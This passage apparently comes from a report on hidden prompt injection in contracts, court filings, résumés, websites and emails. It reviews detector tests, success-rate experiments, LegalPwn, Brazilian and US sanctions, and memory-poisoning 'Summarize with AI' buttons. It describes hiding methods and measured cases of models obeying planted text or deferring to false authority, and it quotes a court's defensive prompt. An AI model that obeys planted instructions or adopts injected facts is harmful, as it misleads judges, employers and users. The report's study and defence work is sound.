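Detectors can also miss a payload when other text surrounds it. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four payloads in the first three rows of the taxonomy when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts containing those three. PIGuard detected all four alone, but flagged 54% of the contracts containing them.

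Shorter passages might reduce this loss, but there would be more of them, and so more chances for a false alarm. Some detectors also perform poorly on short fragments. Prompt Guard 1's false-alarm rate on contract text was 37 percentage points higher at 64 tokens than at 96.

Among the detectors that passed most clean contracts, none recognised more than two of the five subtler instructions, which were worded like part of a contract. This was true even when the instructions were tested alone, so the surrounding text was not the main reason the detectors missed them. The detectors almost never recognised claims that a point was settled or out of scope.

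### A prompted model and the two-stage check

Heimann and colleagues also gave the passages to two general-purpose models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable and more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. They asked each model whether the passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader, and told it to consider whom an instruction was aimed at and what effect it would have. Opus scored the altered contract above its clean copy in every pair. Haiku did so in 97% of pairs on the public contracts and 98% on the private ones.

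Opus also scored contracts with harmless insertions higher than their clean copies more often than chance would predict, but not by enough to flag them. Haiku, however, flagged the harmless request to mention the effective date in 80% of cases.

In the two-stage check, Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only the passages Haiku flags. In the private contracts, this caught 90.0% of the inserted instructions, with no false alarms on clean contracts or on the effective-date request. Having Opus read everything cost 6.5 times as much, because in the two-stage check most passages never reached Opus. Ignoring Haiku's less confident alarms worked less well, catching 84.4% of the instructions and still flagging 65% of the effective-date requests.

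As the second stage, Opus can only remove alarms, so whatever Haiku misses gets through. Opus was also stricter than Haiku about claims without an instruction and recognised fewer of them, so it can discard correct alarms about these claims.

Haiku's false-alarm rates of 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to exactly one and three contracts out of 60, which suggests that the researchers tested the Claude models on only the 60 selected contracts from each collection. If so, the true rate could be as high as about 6% even where the test found no false alarms. The researchers also did not design the payloads to fool the checking model.

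### How often the answer comes out false

Heimann and colleagues measured detection but never asked a model the service-level question about an altered contract, so their results do not show how often a review system would wrongly answer "no". How often detectors catch a payload does not show how well it would work on the reviewing model.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often hidden instructions in contracts succeed. In the closest experiment, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), five models turned invented suppliers' offers and other industrial documents into structured records, for example by extracting an offer's price and terms. The planted instruction succeeded in 65.1% of the 3,000 trials overall, and in 62.8% of those with suppliers' offers.

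The results behind these averages differed widely between models. Three small open models followed the instructions in 84% to 90% of trials, GPT-4o in 55.8% and Claude Sonnet in 10.7%. (The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.) In half of the trials, the researchers also put the instruction at the end of the prompt, where a supplier normally can't write. The more relevant figure for contracts is the 57.0% success rate for instructions inside the document.

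The goal of the instruction also mattered. Claude Sonnet almost never obeyed instructions to ignore its task, change the output format or leave something out, but instructions to replace a true fact with a false one succeeded in 45% of its trials and in all of GPT-4o's. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. A false "no" to the service-level question would also replace a true fact, so a model's resistance to crude overrides is weak evidence of how it would handle a well-worded clause.

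The 45% may be somewhat too high, because a program judged whether attacks had succeeded by searching the output for planted words or values. It may have counted answers that quoted a false value only to warn about it. In one case, Claude Sonnet reported an attempt to change a price to one cent and correctly recorded $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number did not belong in the document, but repeated the number in the warning.

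A model can misread a legal obligation even when a file contains no hidden instruction. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gave eight AI assistants and coding agents a slide stating that a contractor would cover a client's losses, with text boxes arranged so that software might read them in reverse. In 40 of 80 trials, they answered that the client would cover the contractor's losses.

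*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) introduces a test set based on more than 7,500 real contracts into which the researchers inserted contradictions. Models often missed the subtle ones, according to the Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki's article *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (Kancelaria Skarbiec, 2026).

### False legal knowledge and claims of authority

The claim that lawyers have already settled a point misleads a model only if the model gives it more weight than the rest of the contract. Research on false legal information suggests that models often do.

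Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave five models the facts of 3,323 Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four similar crimes the defendant had committed. They then added a sentence saying that someone, ranging from a primary-school pupil to a judge, believed one of the wrong answers. This opinion has no legal weight, so the models' answers should have stayed the same.

| Model | Correct without an opinion | Correct after a pupil's opinion | Correct after a judge's or lawyer's opinion (lower of the two) |
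|---|---|---|---|
| Farui (a legal model) | 84.9% | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 64.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 | 67.9% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 54.7% | 47.8% |

The speaker's authority mattered much more for some models than for others. Llama 3 lost 26 percentage points after the pupil's opinion and 30 after the expert's, so the mere mention of a wrong crime seems to have caused most of the loss. The speaker's legal rank had the most effect on Farui, the model with legal training, which lost 11 points after the pupil's opinion and 29 after the expert's.

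Hu and colleagues tested three remedies for a related manipulation, in which they added facts or legal criteria from a similar crime. Supplying the relevant law helped most models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and showing two example cases made Farui perform worse. No remedy solved the problem, though all five models tested are now old.

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered without documents, with the correct documents, and with altered documents that pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material.

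| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the altered documents led the two stronger models to specific wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. Their figures only partly support the comparison with medicine, because with altered material four of the seven models scored even lower on medical questions than on legal ones.

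The results are also hard to apply to contracts. A model that answers from the text of an altered law gets the law wrong, but it has read the document correctly. In a contract review, the model is supposed to rely on the document. It errs when it accepts a statement in the contract about the contract's own contents, such as that it contains no service levels, despite clauses that show otherwise.

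*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) separates claims from instructions more directly, although it concerns models that judge the work of AI agents. A note stating that a particular kind of failure was present changed the verdicts far more than a note asking the judge to check for it. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to an expert in the field. A note that named a source but contained no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. These results suggest that the claims that most detectors miss could be at least as effective as open instructions. On four of the five datasets, however, the judge was easier to mislead into condemning correct work than into approving flawed work. If models that review contracts behave the same way, a false all-clear would be harder to obtain than a false warning.

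Nogacki's article is about visible sentences in contracts, such as a statement that a clause reflects generally accepted practice. Nogacki suspects that such sentences make models more lenient, but says that nobody has measured this for contracts in a controlled experiment. The article cites related evidence, including Malhotra and Dawar's study of 100 decisions by India's Supreme Court, in which a legally irrelevant reference to authority changed Grok 4-3's verdict in 37% of cases. More generally, Chen, Cai and colleagues found in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) that legal models react to legally irrelevant changes.

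Such wording may matter most in close cases. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, Guiming Hardy Chen and coauthors added a fake reference to the weaker of two answers and asked GPT-4 which was better. The reference changed GPT-4's choice in 40% of cases when the answers were similar in quality, but in 4 to 9% when one was clearly better. By analogy, a clause promising "reasonable efforts" to reach 99.9% would be easier to misrepresent than a firm guarantee with penalties.

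### LegalPwn and informal tests by lawyers

Disguising a payload as legal text drew attention in July 2025, when the security company Pangea reported an attack it called LegalPwn. TechTalks covered the report that month in *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025). Despite its name, LegalPwn tested code review rather than contract review. In Pangea's *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, twelve models had to assess a program containing malicious code, and a comment in the program told them to call it safe.

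All twelve models identified the program as dangerous when the comment contained only this instruction. Pangea then put the same instruction after imitation legal notices, such as a copyright warning or a confidentiality statement, and several models classified the program as safe. The attack failed in every test on two Claude models, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4. When the operator told the models to put the safety of the code above everything else, the simple payload succeeded only once, but a more elaborate one still worked on some models.

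The comparison with the bare instruction shows that legal wording can make a payload more effective. It doesn't show by how much, because Pangea recorded only whether each attack succeeded and did not report repeated runs. Pangea also sells a detector, which it says caught every attack. It did not report how often the detector would flag harmless legal notices, although with contracts, avoiding these false alarms is harder than catching attacks.

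Lawyers have also tested hidden instructions. Brainyacts' *Hidden text can undermine your AI* reports that several injection techniques worked on consumer AI tools in tests with law students, but predicts that a simple hidden order about an indemnity clause will fail in many modern tools. Techdirt's *Prompt injection stories* mentions tests by lawyers in which some models detected the attempt and others did not. Neither article gives success rates.

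404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a similar test with a real court document. A plaintiff in Connecticut hid instructions in a motion, and the court later imposed a sanction for doing so. Journalists uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when they asked about an injection, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

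Such an assurance is weak evidence, as the earbud experiment showed. The hidden text did not get the plaintiff a favourable ruling in this one run. But the journalists did not upload a clean copy of the motion for comparison, so the text may still have influenced the decision. It may even have counted against the plaintiff, whose credibility it had damaged, according to ChatGPT's response.

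## Court cases over hidden instructions in filings

In late July 2026, when the plaintiff filed the Connecticut motion containing hidden instructions, several Brazilian judges had already fined lawyers for using them. Most documented cases come from Brazil, perhaps because its courts use AI openly and on a large scale. This gives lawyers a reason to hide instructions, and it also means that more software reads each filing and may detect something unusual.

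### The Parauapebas case

The first known sanction dates from 12 May 2026. Two lawyers in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, had filed a worker's claim for severance pay, overtime and other benefits worth R$842,500. Their petition contained a sentence addressed to artificial intelligence, written in white text on a white background. The labour court fined them 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250 ($16,500), and reported them to the Pará bar and the regional court's disciplinary office. Sagin quotes the ruling at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

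Accounts differ on the intended target. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, write that the lawyers wanted to manipulate Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps Brazil's labour judges draft decisions. But the hidden sentence was an instruction to reply to the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Replying to a petition is the defendant's task, and a judge drafting a decision has no reason to do it, so the wording fits an AI tool used by the employer's lawyer much better than Galileu. Sagin counts both the defendant's side and the court as possible targets. The employer never answered the claim, so there was no reply to weaken.

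It is also unclear whether Galileu or the court found the text. Bush and Gray report that Galileu detected it and blocked it from being processed, and Marques, in *Prompt injection*, also credits Galileu. According to Sagin, the court noticed irregularities while examining the petition and revealed the sentence by changing the font colour. Sagin, who heads the AI commission of another state's bar, also doubts that Brazilian court systems generally filter hidden text. Both accounts could be true if Galileu raised an alert and the judge then checked the file.

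The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, treated the hidden sentence as an affront to the dignity of justice, for which Brazil's code of civil procedure allows a fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim. He set the fine at 10%, partly because the hidden sentence had done no actual harm.

The judge's power to fine the lawyers was less clear, because the same article of the code normally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar. The judge reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client, and that sabotaging the court system is not part of that work. Sagin finds the argument sound, but it is probably the part of the ruling most open to challenge, because the judge had to read an exception into the article. The worker did not have to pay, since only the lawyers had written the petition. The judge also granted part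 of the worker's claim.

### Five more cases in Brazil

Between May and July 2026, similar filings came to light in four other states. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (BBC News Brasil, 2026) describes a case in São Paulo, and *Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026) describes two in Minas Gerais. The news site Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) covered one in Rondônia. The details of the Bahia case come from a short machine-written database entry, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (OECD, 2026).

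| Case | What the hidden text asked for | Who or what noticed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo, claim against a bank | Free legal aid, urgent relief and a summons for the bank | The court's AI tools, under supervision | The judge demanded an explanation |
| Ibirité (Minas Gerais), appeal against a bank | Summaries that favour the claimant | The bank's lawyers | Fine of five minimum wages (about R$8,100), referral to the bar and the police |
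| Belo Horizonte (Minas Gerais), claim against a bank | The same three things as in São Paulo | The judge | Several fines, referral to the bar |
| Rondônia | An influence on AI tools that might read the petition | The court | Provisional suspension by the bar |
| Bahia, labour court | An influence on Galileu | Galileu | Fines and further investigation |

The law firm in São Paulo filed its petition in 2025, but the court did not find the hidden text until 2026. A guidance note for judges in Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), included the same sentence as an example on 5 May, two weeks before the São Paulo judge asked the firm to explain it. The wording had therefore probably spread between lawyers or through a shared template. The firm told the BBC that many people help produce its filings and that it was investigating where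 the text came from.

In Ibirité, the claimant's lawyer put the instruction in the page footers to make AI summaries side with the claimant and state that the earlier ruling contained technical errors in dismissing the case as out of time. When the bank's lawyers found the text, the claimant's lawyer called it a technical error and withdrew the appeal. Judge Patrícia Froes Dayrell rejected this explanation, finding that the lawyer had acted deliberately and violated the equality of the two sides. A technical error seems unlikely to produce a passage that favours one party and criticises a particular ruling.

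The bar in Rondônia went further than the courts by suspending the lawyer. Because of the publicity and the seriousness of the allegation, it did so before the court had formally notified it of the case. Its president, Márcio Nogueira, said the bar was judging only the alleged use of hidden means to interfere with a judge's decision, not the use of AI. The suspension was provisional and still needed the bar council's approval. But a lawyer who cannot work may lose far more than the fine in Ibirité, even if the disciplinary process ends in acquittal.

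### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut for alleged privacy violations and discrimination. 404 Media reports that two of his filings contained instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model to agree with the filings. Someone at the court, rather than any software, found the text after noticing that the two documents had more white space than Elliott's other filings.

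Elliott hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon clip. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically but let the lawsuit continue with paper filings. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that Elliott had received an explicit warning. Courts usually read filings by people without lawyers generously, but Spader held that this did not extend to deliberate deception.

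Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so there was no AI for the instructions to influence. Spader wrote that this "does not excuse its impropriety", just as a concealed lie remains improper even if the intended victim never reads it. The judge compared the hidden text to secret contact with a judge or juror, which is unfair because the other side cannot hear it and respond. Spader still welcomed the use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

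Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an audit of the court's systems and could have had only two outcomes. If the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the text, and if it did, the text would confirm that a machine had read the filing. The first prediction was wrong because a person discovered the text. Elliott also left out the most important outcome, in which an AI tool follows the instruction, produces a favourable analysis and nobody notices. An audit didn't need to ask for a favourable result, since a request for a harmless code word would have tested the same thing.

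Elliott also argued that the sanction would not prevent hidden text, because a clerk scans paper filings and pale grey letters could survive the scan. This objection has some merit, because although white letters disappear when printed, Murray's tests showed that OCR software can read text too faint for most people to notice.

Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* summarises comments on the case by Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, who warned that the same trick could be used on opposing lawyers. A party could hide instructions in a witness statement, an expert report or the documents it hands over before trial, and wait for the other side to run the text through a summarising tool. The wording in Parauapebas suggests somebody had already tried something similar. Lawyers may be easier targets than judges because they must read large amounts of material that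 their opponents chose or wrote. Schlegel wants tools to show suspicious text to a person instead of silently acting on it.

### Two cases at Brazil's Supreme Court

Reports from September to November 2026 describe two cases at Brazil's Supreme Court. The first began when the court's technology department alerted the office of Judge Cristiano Zanin. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, found two identical hidden passages in a petition for a public employee who had lost her post in a dispute over racial quotas. The passages used more than 400 words to set out the arguments in her favour and suggest an outcome for the appeal.

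This hidden text was therefore mostly argument. A lawyer may make the same arguments openly in a petition, but the other side can then answer them. Most of the detectors that Heimann and colleagues tested missed similar text, which contained claims but no instructions.

The lawyer admitted hiding the passages, took personal responsibility and said the client had not known. The lawyer said they had acted out of distress that the lower courts had not examined the client's argument. Zanin, who said he does not use AI in his analyses, referred the matter to the bar and federal prosecutors. On 25 September, the first day of an online vote, Zanin and Judge Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. The vote had not yet finished.

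Five days later Moraes imposed a R$5,000 fine on another lawyer, who represented a defendant accused over the 8 January 2023 attacks on government buildings (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). The court's technical staff found that the petition contained a short hidden instruction to reject all GPT commands. They classified it as a possible attempt to bypass the safeguards of the court's AI or override its instructions. Unlike the text in Zanin's case, the instruction did not specify a particular result, so at most it might have stopped a tool from working properly.

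The second lawyer denied inserting anything, saying that a colleague had prepared the document and the lawyer had only filed it. Moraes nevertheless found an affront to the dignity of justice and a breach of the duty of truthfulness, and referred the case to the bar and federal prosecutors. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026), which appeared in November, concerns the same R$5,000 fine, not a third case. By then the lawyer had appealed.

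The fine in Parauapebas was about 17 times as large as the one Moraes imposed at the Supreme Court. The Parauapebas judge calculated the fine as a percentage of a large claim, so the difference is a poor measure of how serious the two attempts were. A fine of R$5,000 may not deter a lawyer who expects not to be caught, but a referral to the bar can threaten a career.

### Why courts punish attempts that had no effect

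None of these case reports shows that hidden text changed a decision. Under the Parauapebas ruling, the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed a document containing the instruction, whether or not a model read it, obeyed it or harmed anyone. Spader reached a similar conclusion from the principle that anything meant to influence a court must be said openly.

This approach also has a practical basis. To prove an effect, a court would have to test its AI tool on both the filing and a clean copy, which may be impossible if the tool has since changed. If the instructions targeted an opponent's private AI tool, the court might not even know which model to test. Requiring proof of an effect would let almost everyone who hides instructions go unpunished. Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt injection em documentos judiciais* (2026), a law firm's paper, accordingly treats intention and effect as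 separate matters of evidence.

If the effect of a hidden prompt does not matter, the intention behind it matters more. CIJMG calls hidden prompts inherently intentional, but calls it negligence when a lawyer copies false citations from a chatbot without checking them. This is convincing for the person who wrote the hidden text, but someone else may have signed the filing, as the lawyer in Moraes's case claimed and the São Paulo firm implied in its statement.

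The Parauapebas judge held the lawyers responsible for everything in a petition they had signed. This gives lawyers a good reason to check their files and stops them from escaping a sanction by blaming an unnamed colleague. However, a lawyer who did not know about the hidden text has been careless rather than dishonest, and by CIJMG's distinction deserves different treatment. In such a case, a fine for failing to check the file would be easier to justify than a finding of fraud.

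CIJMG recommends that before imposing a fine for an affront to justice, the judge should ask the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt and warn of the consequences. This could help to distinguish careless lawyers from dishonest ones. A lawyer who did not know about the prompt can then investigate, while one who falsely denies it makes the offence worse. The answer will not always settle the question, because either kind of lawyer can blame a colleague. The file's editing history or the firm's other filings may then be better evidence.

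### From 11 known cases to 83

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, opened an internal investigation into hidden instructions in filings on 20 May 2026. By early June it had identified at least 11 cases from four states, according to Ferraz. In November, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported that the court had found hidden instructions in at least 40 filings. One of the court's cases concerned a murder, and RedeTV! reports that the hidden text asked AI systems to accept the defence's arguments. The television programme *Fantástico* reported on 1 November that it had counted 83 cases across state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Court.

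These figures show that lawyers in many places have tried to influence court software, but not that attempts are becoming more frequent. Courts began searching for hidden text in earnest in 2026, and they can find it in old filings as well as new ones. The counts also overlap and use different units, since one case can contain several filings.

The 83 cases don't give a rate either, because the number of filings that the courts searched is unknown. Sagin cites official figures from 2023 for Codex, a national database with about 144 million cases and 3.6 billion documents. Eighty-three cases would be a tiny share of that, but most of those documents predate the practice, and nobody has checked them all. Future audits of Codex seem unlikely to find hidden text as easily as Sagin expects, because the database stores documents as plain text, in which a formerly white sentence looks like any other.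 An audit could search for typical commands, but it would struggle to recognise hidden arguments like those in Zanin's case.

The counts also leave out attempts that nobody noticed. Melo & Alcântara point out that judges and opposing lawyers normally have neither the duty nor the tools to examine a PDF beyond what appears on the screen. The lack of a proven success is therefore weak evidence that no attempt has succeeded. Even a full count of attempts would not give a success rate, which depends on how often a court or an opponent gave the file to a model and how the model reacted.

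### Guidance for courts and lawyers

Sagin describes a note that Rondônia's state court issued in 2025, before the first sanction. It recommended converting documents to plain text, keeping detailed logs and requiring human review, among other measures. Converting a document to plain text makes a sentence in white text visible to anyone who reads the converted version, but doesn't stop the sentence from reaching the model.

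The guidance from Minas Gerais followed in May 2026. In it, CIJMG tells judges to limit AI to tasks such as summarising and searching, and never to let it weigh evidence or decide a case. CIJMG says hidden instructions may be punishable as litigation in bad faith, an affront to the dignity of justice or, in the most serious cases, the crime of procedural fraud. It also recommends informing the bar and prosecutors. In July, CIJAC's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) adopted this guidance for the state of Acre, along with a federal court's security protocol.

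CIJMG also supplies a defensive prompt that judges can add to their requests. It tells the model to ignore instructions from the parties and report any it finds. It also tells the model to draft a section that condemns the responsible party and sets the fine at the maximum. This is hard to reconcile with CIJMG's advice to question the party first and not to delegate decisions to AI. A judge who receives a finished draft with the maximum fine may be less inclined to question the party, which may have filed someone else's document as evidence without knowing it contained hidden instructions.

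On 9 June, the National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, approved national guidance. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) recommends that courts record any hidden instruction in the case file, so that the judge and both parties know about it. The record may state which document contained the text, how the author hid it, what the AI system did with it, and which versions of the model and its instructions were in use. The CNJ leaves any punishment to the judge.

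The two notes also disagree about what to do with the hidden text. CIJMG suggests filters that remove it. The CNJ wants courts to keep it away from the model but preserve it, because it may be evidence. The CNJ's approach is better suited to the cases above, because silent deletion would protect the person who inserted the text, and judges needed the exact wording to work out whom a lawyer was trying to influence.

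CIJMG expects a critical reading by the judge's staff to neutralise any injection that gets past the filters. The CNJ considers human review essential but not sufficient, because a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. Gibney's email test supports the CNJ's view, since none of the ten false summaries contained any sign of manipulation. The CNJ therefore wants reviewers to see which passages a summary relies on. It also warns that review can become a formality when courts have too many cases.

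RedeTV! reports that Brazil's national bar considers hidden commands in filings unacceptable and wants those responsible held to account. In the United States, existing rules would probably cover a lawyer who did the same. Bush and Gray cite the American Bar Association's model rules, which require honesty towards the court and fairness to the opposing side, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets courts sanction improper filings. They add that a lawyer who relies on AI without safeguards against hidden instructions may breach the duty of competence.

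Professional rules do not bind a company that hides an instruction in a business letter or a draft contract. Bush and Gray think the victim could sue for fraud or unfair competition, depending on the circumstances. It would usually be harder to win such a suit than it was for the courts to impose sanctions in these cases, because a fraud plaintiff generally has to prove that the deception caused a loss.

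## Field data on hidden text and on manipulated reviews

The count from Brazil covers only known cases. To estimate how common hidden text is, researchers have to search a whole collection of documents, including those nobody suspected. The largest such search covered résumés.

### Nearly 200,000 résumés

The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues uses two collections from the recruiting company hireEZ. The recent collection has 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The long-term collection, taken from the software that employers use to manage applications, has 113,405 résumés from July 2019 to December 2025.

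For the count, the researchers used the cheaper of their two detectors, which starts by looking for tiny or faint text. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the recent collection and 0.91% of the long-term one. Running the page-comparison detector on every résumé would have taken about 1,380 hours and cost $2,680, compared with 75 hours and $20 for the cheaper one.

To check the count, they ran both detectors on the recent collection. Both produced a result for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers examined some of these by hand:

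| Flagged by | Résumés | Examined by hand | Confirmed as injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the cheaper detector | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the page comparison | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

A case counted as confirmed only if the text was in the file, a reader could hardly see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence automated screening. Many of the cheaper detector's false alarms came from decorative text the same colour as the background or from watermark fragments left by conversion software. The page comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

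Zhang and colleagues call their figure of about 1% a conservative lower bound, but the check only partly supports this. Scaling each group by its confirmed share gives about 724 real injections, or 1.17% of the 62,029 résumés. The cheaper detector had flagged 793, or 1.28%, because its false alarms, about 110, outnumbered the 41 injections that only the page comparison found.

The last row is the main source of uncertainty. None of the 100 résumés checked from the 61,151 that neither detector flagged contained hidden text, but the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 3%. That would mean some 1,800 missed injections, more than twice as many as the detectors found. About 1% is a reasonable estimate of the share these methods can detect, but the true share could be considerably higher.

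### Hidden text that contains no command

An explicit instruction appeared in only 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the recent collection and 4.3% of those in the long-term one. The rest contained hidden material that would look normal in a résumé if visible. Lists of skills, such as programming tools, were the most common. Other applicants hid work experience, degrees, certificates or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement.

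About 60% of the résumés with instructions combined several techniques, such as an order to ignore the earlier request and a recommendation to hire the applicant. About 28% contained only a simple demand. The researchers found none of the seemingly meaningless strings that automated optimisation produces in laboratory attacks, so real applicants seem to write their own instructions or copy readable ones.

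These percentages correspond to about 139 résumés with an instruction, or one in 1,400. This is the better figure to compare with the results of searches for hidden commands elsewhere. The larger figure also matters to employers, since a hidden certificate can mislead a screening system as much as a hidden command can.

A hidden skill may even work better than a hidden order to hire the applicant. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing it with the job's requirements. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the hidden skill ends up in the right field while the order may be lost at this stage.

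General injection detectors are of little use against such texts. The researchers tested three on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed injections. PromptGuard caught five and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel caught 87, but it also flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. The test set is less suitable for judging the researchers' own two detectors, because it included only injections that both detectors had already found.

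### A rise in 2024, then a fall

Applicants were hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models. In each half-year between 2019 and 2023, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of the résumés in the long-term collection. In the early cases, applicants mainly hid skills, experience and other job-related text, presumably to match the keyword searches of older recruiting software.

The share of résumés with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 but fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the recent collection, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to around 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract mentions a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but in its most recent data only the estimated number of injected résumés is still growing, because hireEZ's product receives more résumés than before.

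Zhang and colleagues think that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the résumés contain no evidence of the applicants' motives. Explicit instructions make up a larger share of the injections in the recent collection, but it is uncertain whether they are becoming more common, because the two collections come from different sources as well as different periods.

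The practice occurs across different groups of applicants. In the recent collection, the detector flagged 1.07% of applicants with a bachelor's degree, 1.26% of those with a master's and 0.56% of those with a PhD, though the PhD figure represents only seven flagged people. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, and its rate was close to the average.

The study does not show whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. The data included no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the texts on live screening systems to avoid harming applicants. Privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés, so outsiders cannot check this count, though they can apply the detectors to other collections.

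### Research papers

Hidden prompts in scientific manuscripts received wide attention in July 2025. Lin reported on 18 preprints that contained them, but this count does not show what share of all preprints have hidden prompts. Murray searched 3,257 accepted conference papers and found none. If the search tool had reliably recognised such prompts, the true rate among the published versions would probably be below about one in 1,100.

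Neither search shows whether a reviewer gave a model a manuscript containing a hidden prompt, or whether such a prompt changed a real rating.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Some companies put promotional instructions in a link instead of a document. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found buttons whose requests also included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some requests contained complete advertising copy.

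Many assistants keep such facts and preferences between conversations. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the blog's owner, and the finance chief has forgotten the click.

This attack differs from those in earlier sections because the planted text arrives as the user's own request. Software that separates documents from requests would therefore not recognise that an outsider wrote it. The contaminated memory could also affect the analysis of a clean document, so even a thorough inspection of a supplier's file would not reveal the cause.

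Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools make it easy to add buttons containing such prompts, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants.

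The figure of 50 is the number of differently worded prompts, not the number of emails or clicks. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined in total, so the share containing these prompts cannot be calculated. It also does not say how many people used the links. A search of email also misses buttons that appear only on websites.

In a demonstration with a fictional website, an assistant saved the site as a trusted source, which is some evidence that the technique works. But Microsoft did not report how often this happens or whether it changes later recommendations. It found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

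### Websites and phishing emails

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched the company's data for websites with hidden or misleading instructions to AI systems. *Fooling AI Agents*, which Unit 42 published in March 2026, describes a scam page selling "military glasses" that was designed to get past an AI system that checks advertisements. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, which presented the advertisement as already approved. The attackers labelled the methods in the page's code.

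Other pages had aims closer to falsifying feedback or assessments. One business website told AI systems to produce only positive reviews and leave out criticism, and a personal website told them to rate its owner as an extremely qualified candidate. A page that impersonated a betting site put its instruction in visible footer text, where few visitors would look.

Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advertisement checker. It had little information about which techniques succeed, so it rated each attack by the harm the attacker intended. Its "high severity" rating for the scam page therefore does not mean the attack did much damage.

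Two larger searches have confirmed that real websites contain injections. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google examined a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, in research published in April 2026. The security company Forcepoint looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. But a phrase search like Forcepoint's or Securelist's would miss nearly all the hidden text in the résumés, because it contains no such phrases.

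Searches can also count harmless pages. Unit 42's own article begins with a visible message that tells AI agents to treat it as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A loose definition would count this message as an instruction planted in a web page, although its purpose is to protect the reader's AI system.

The phishing emails that Barracuda reported in October 2026 are clearer evidence of criminal intent, since their senders were already trying to deceive the recipient. But finding such emails does not show how common they are among all phishing emails or how often an assistant's summary made one look safe.

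### How fake reviews gain weight in a summary

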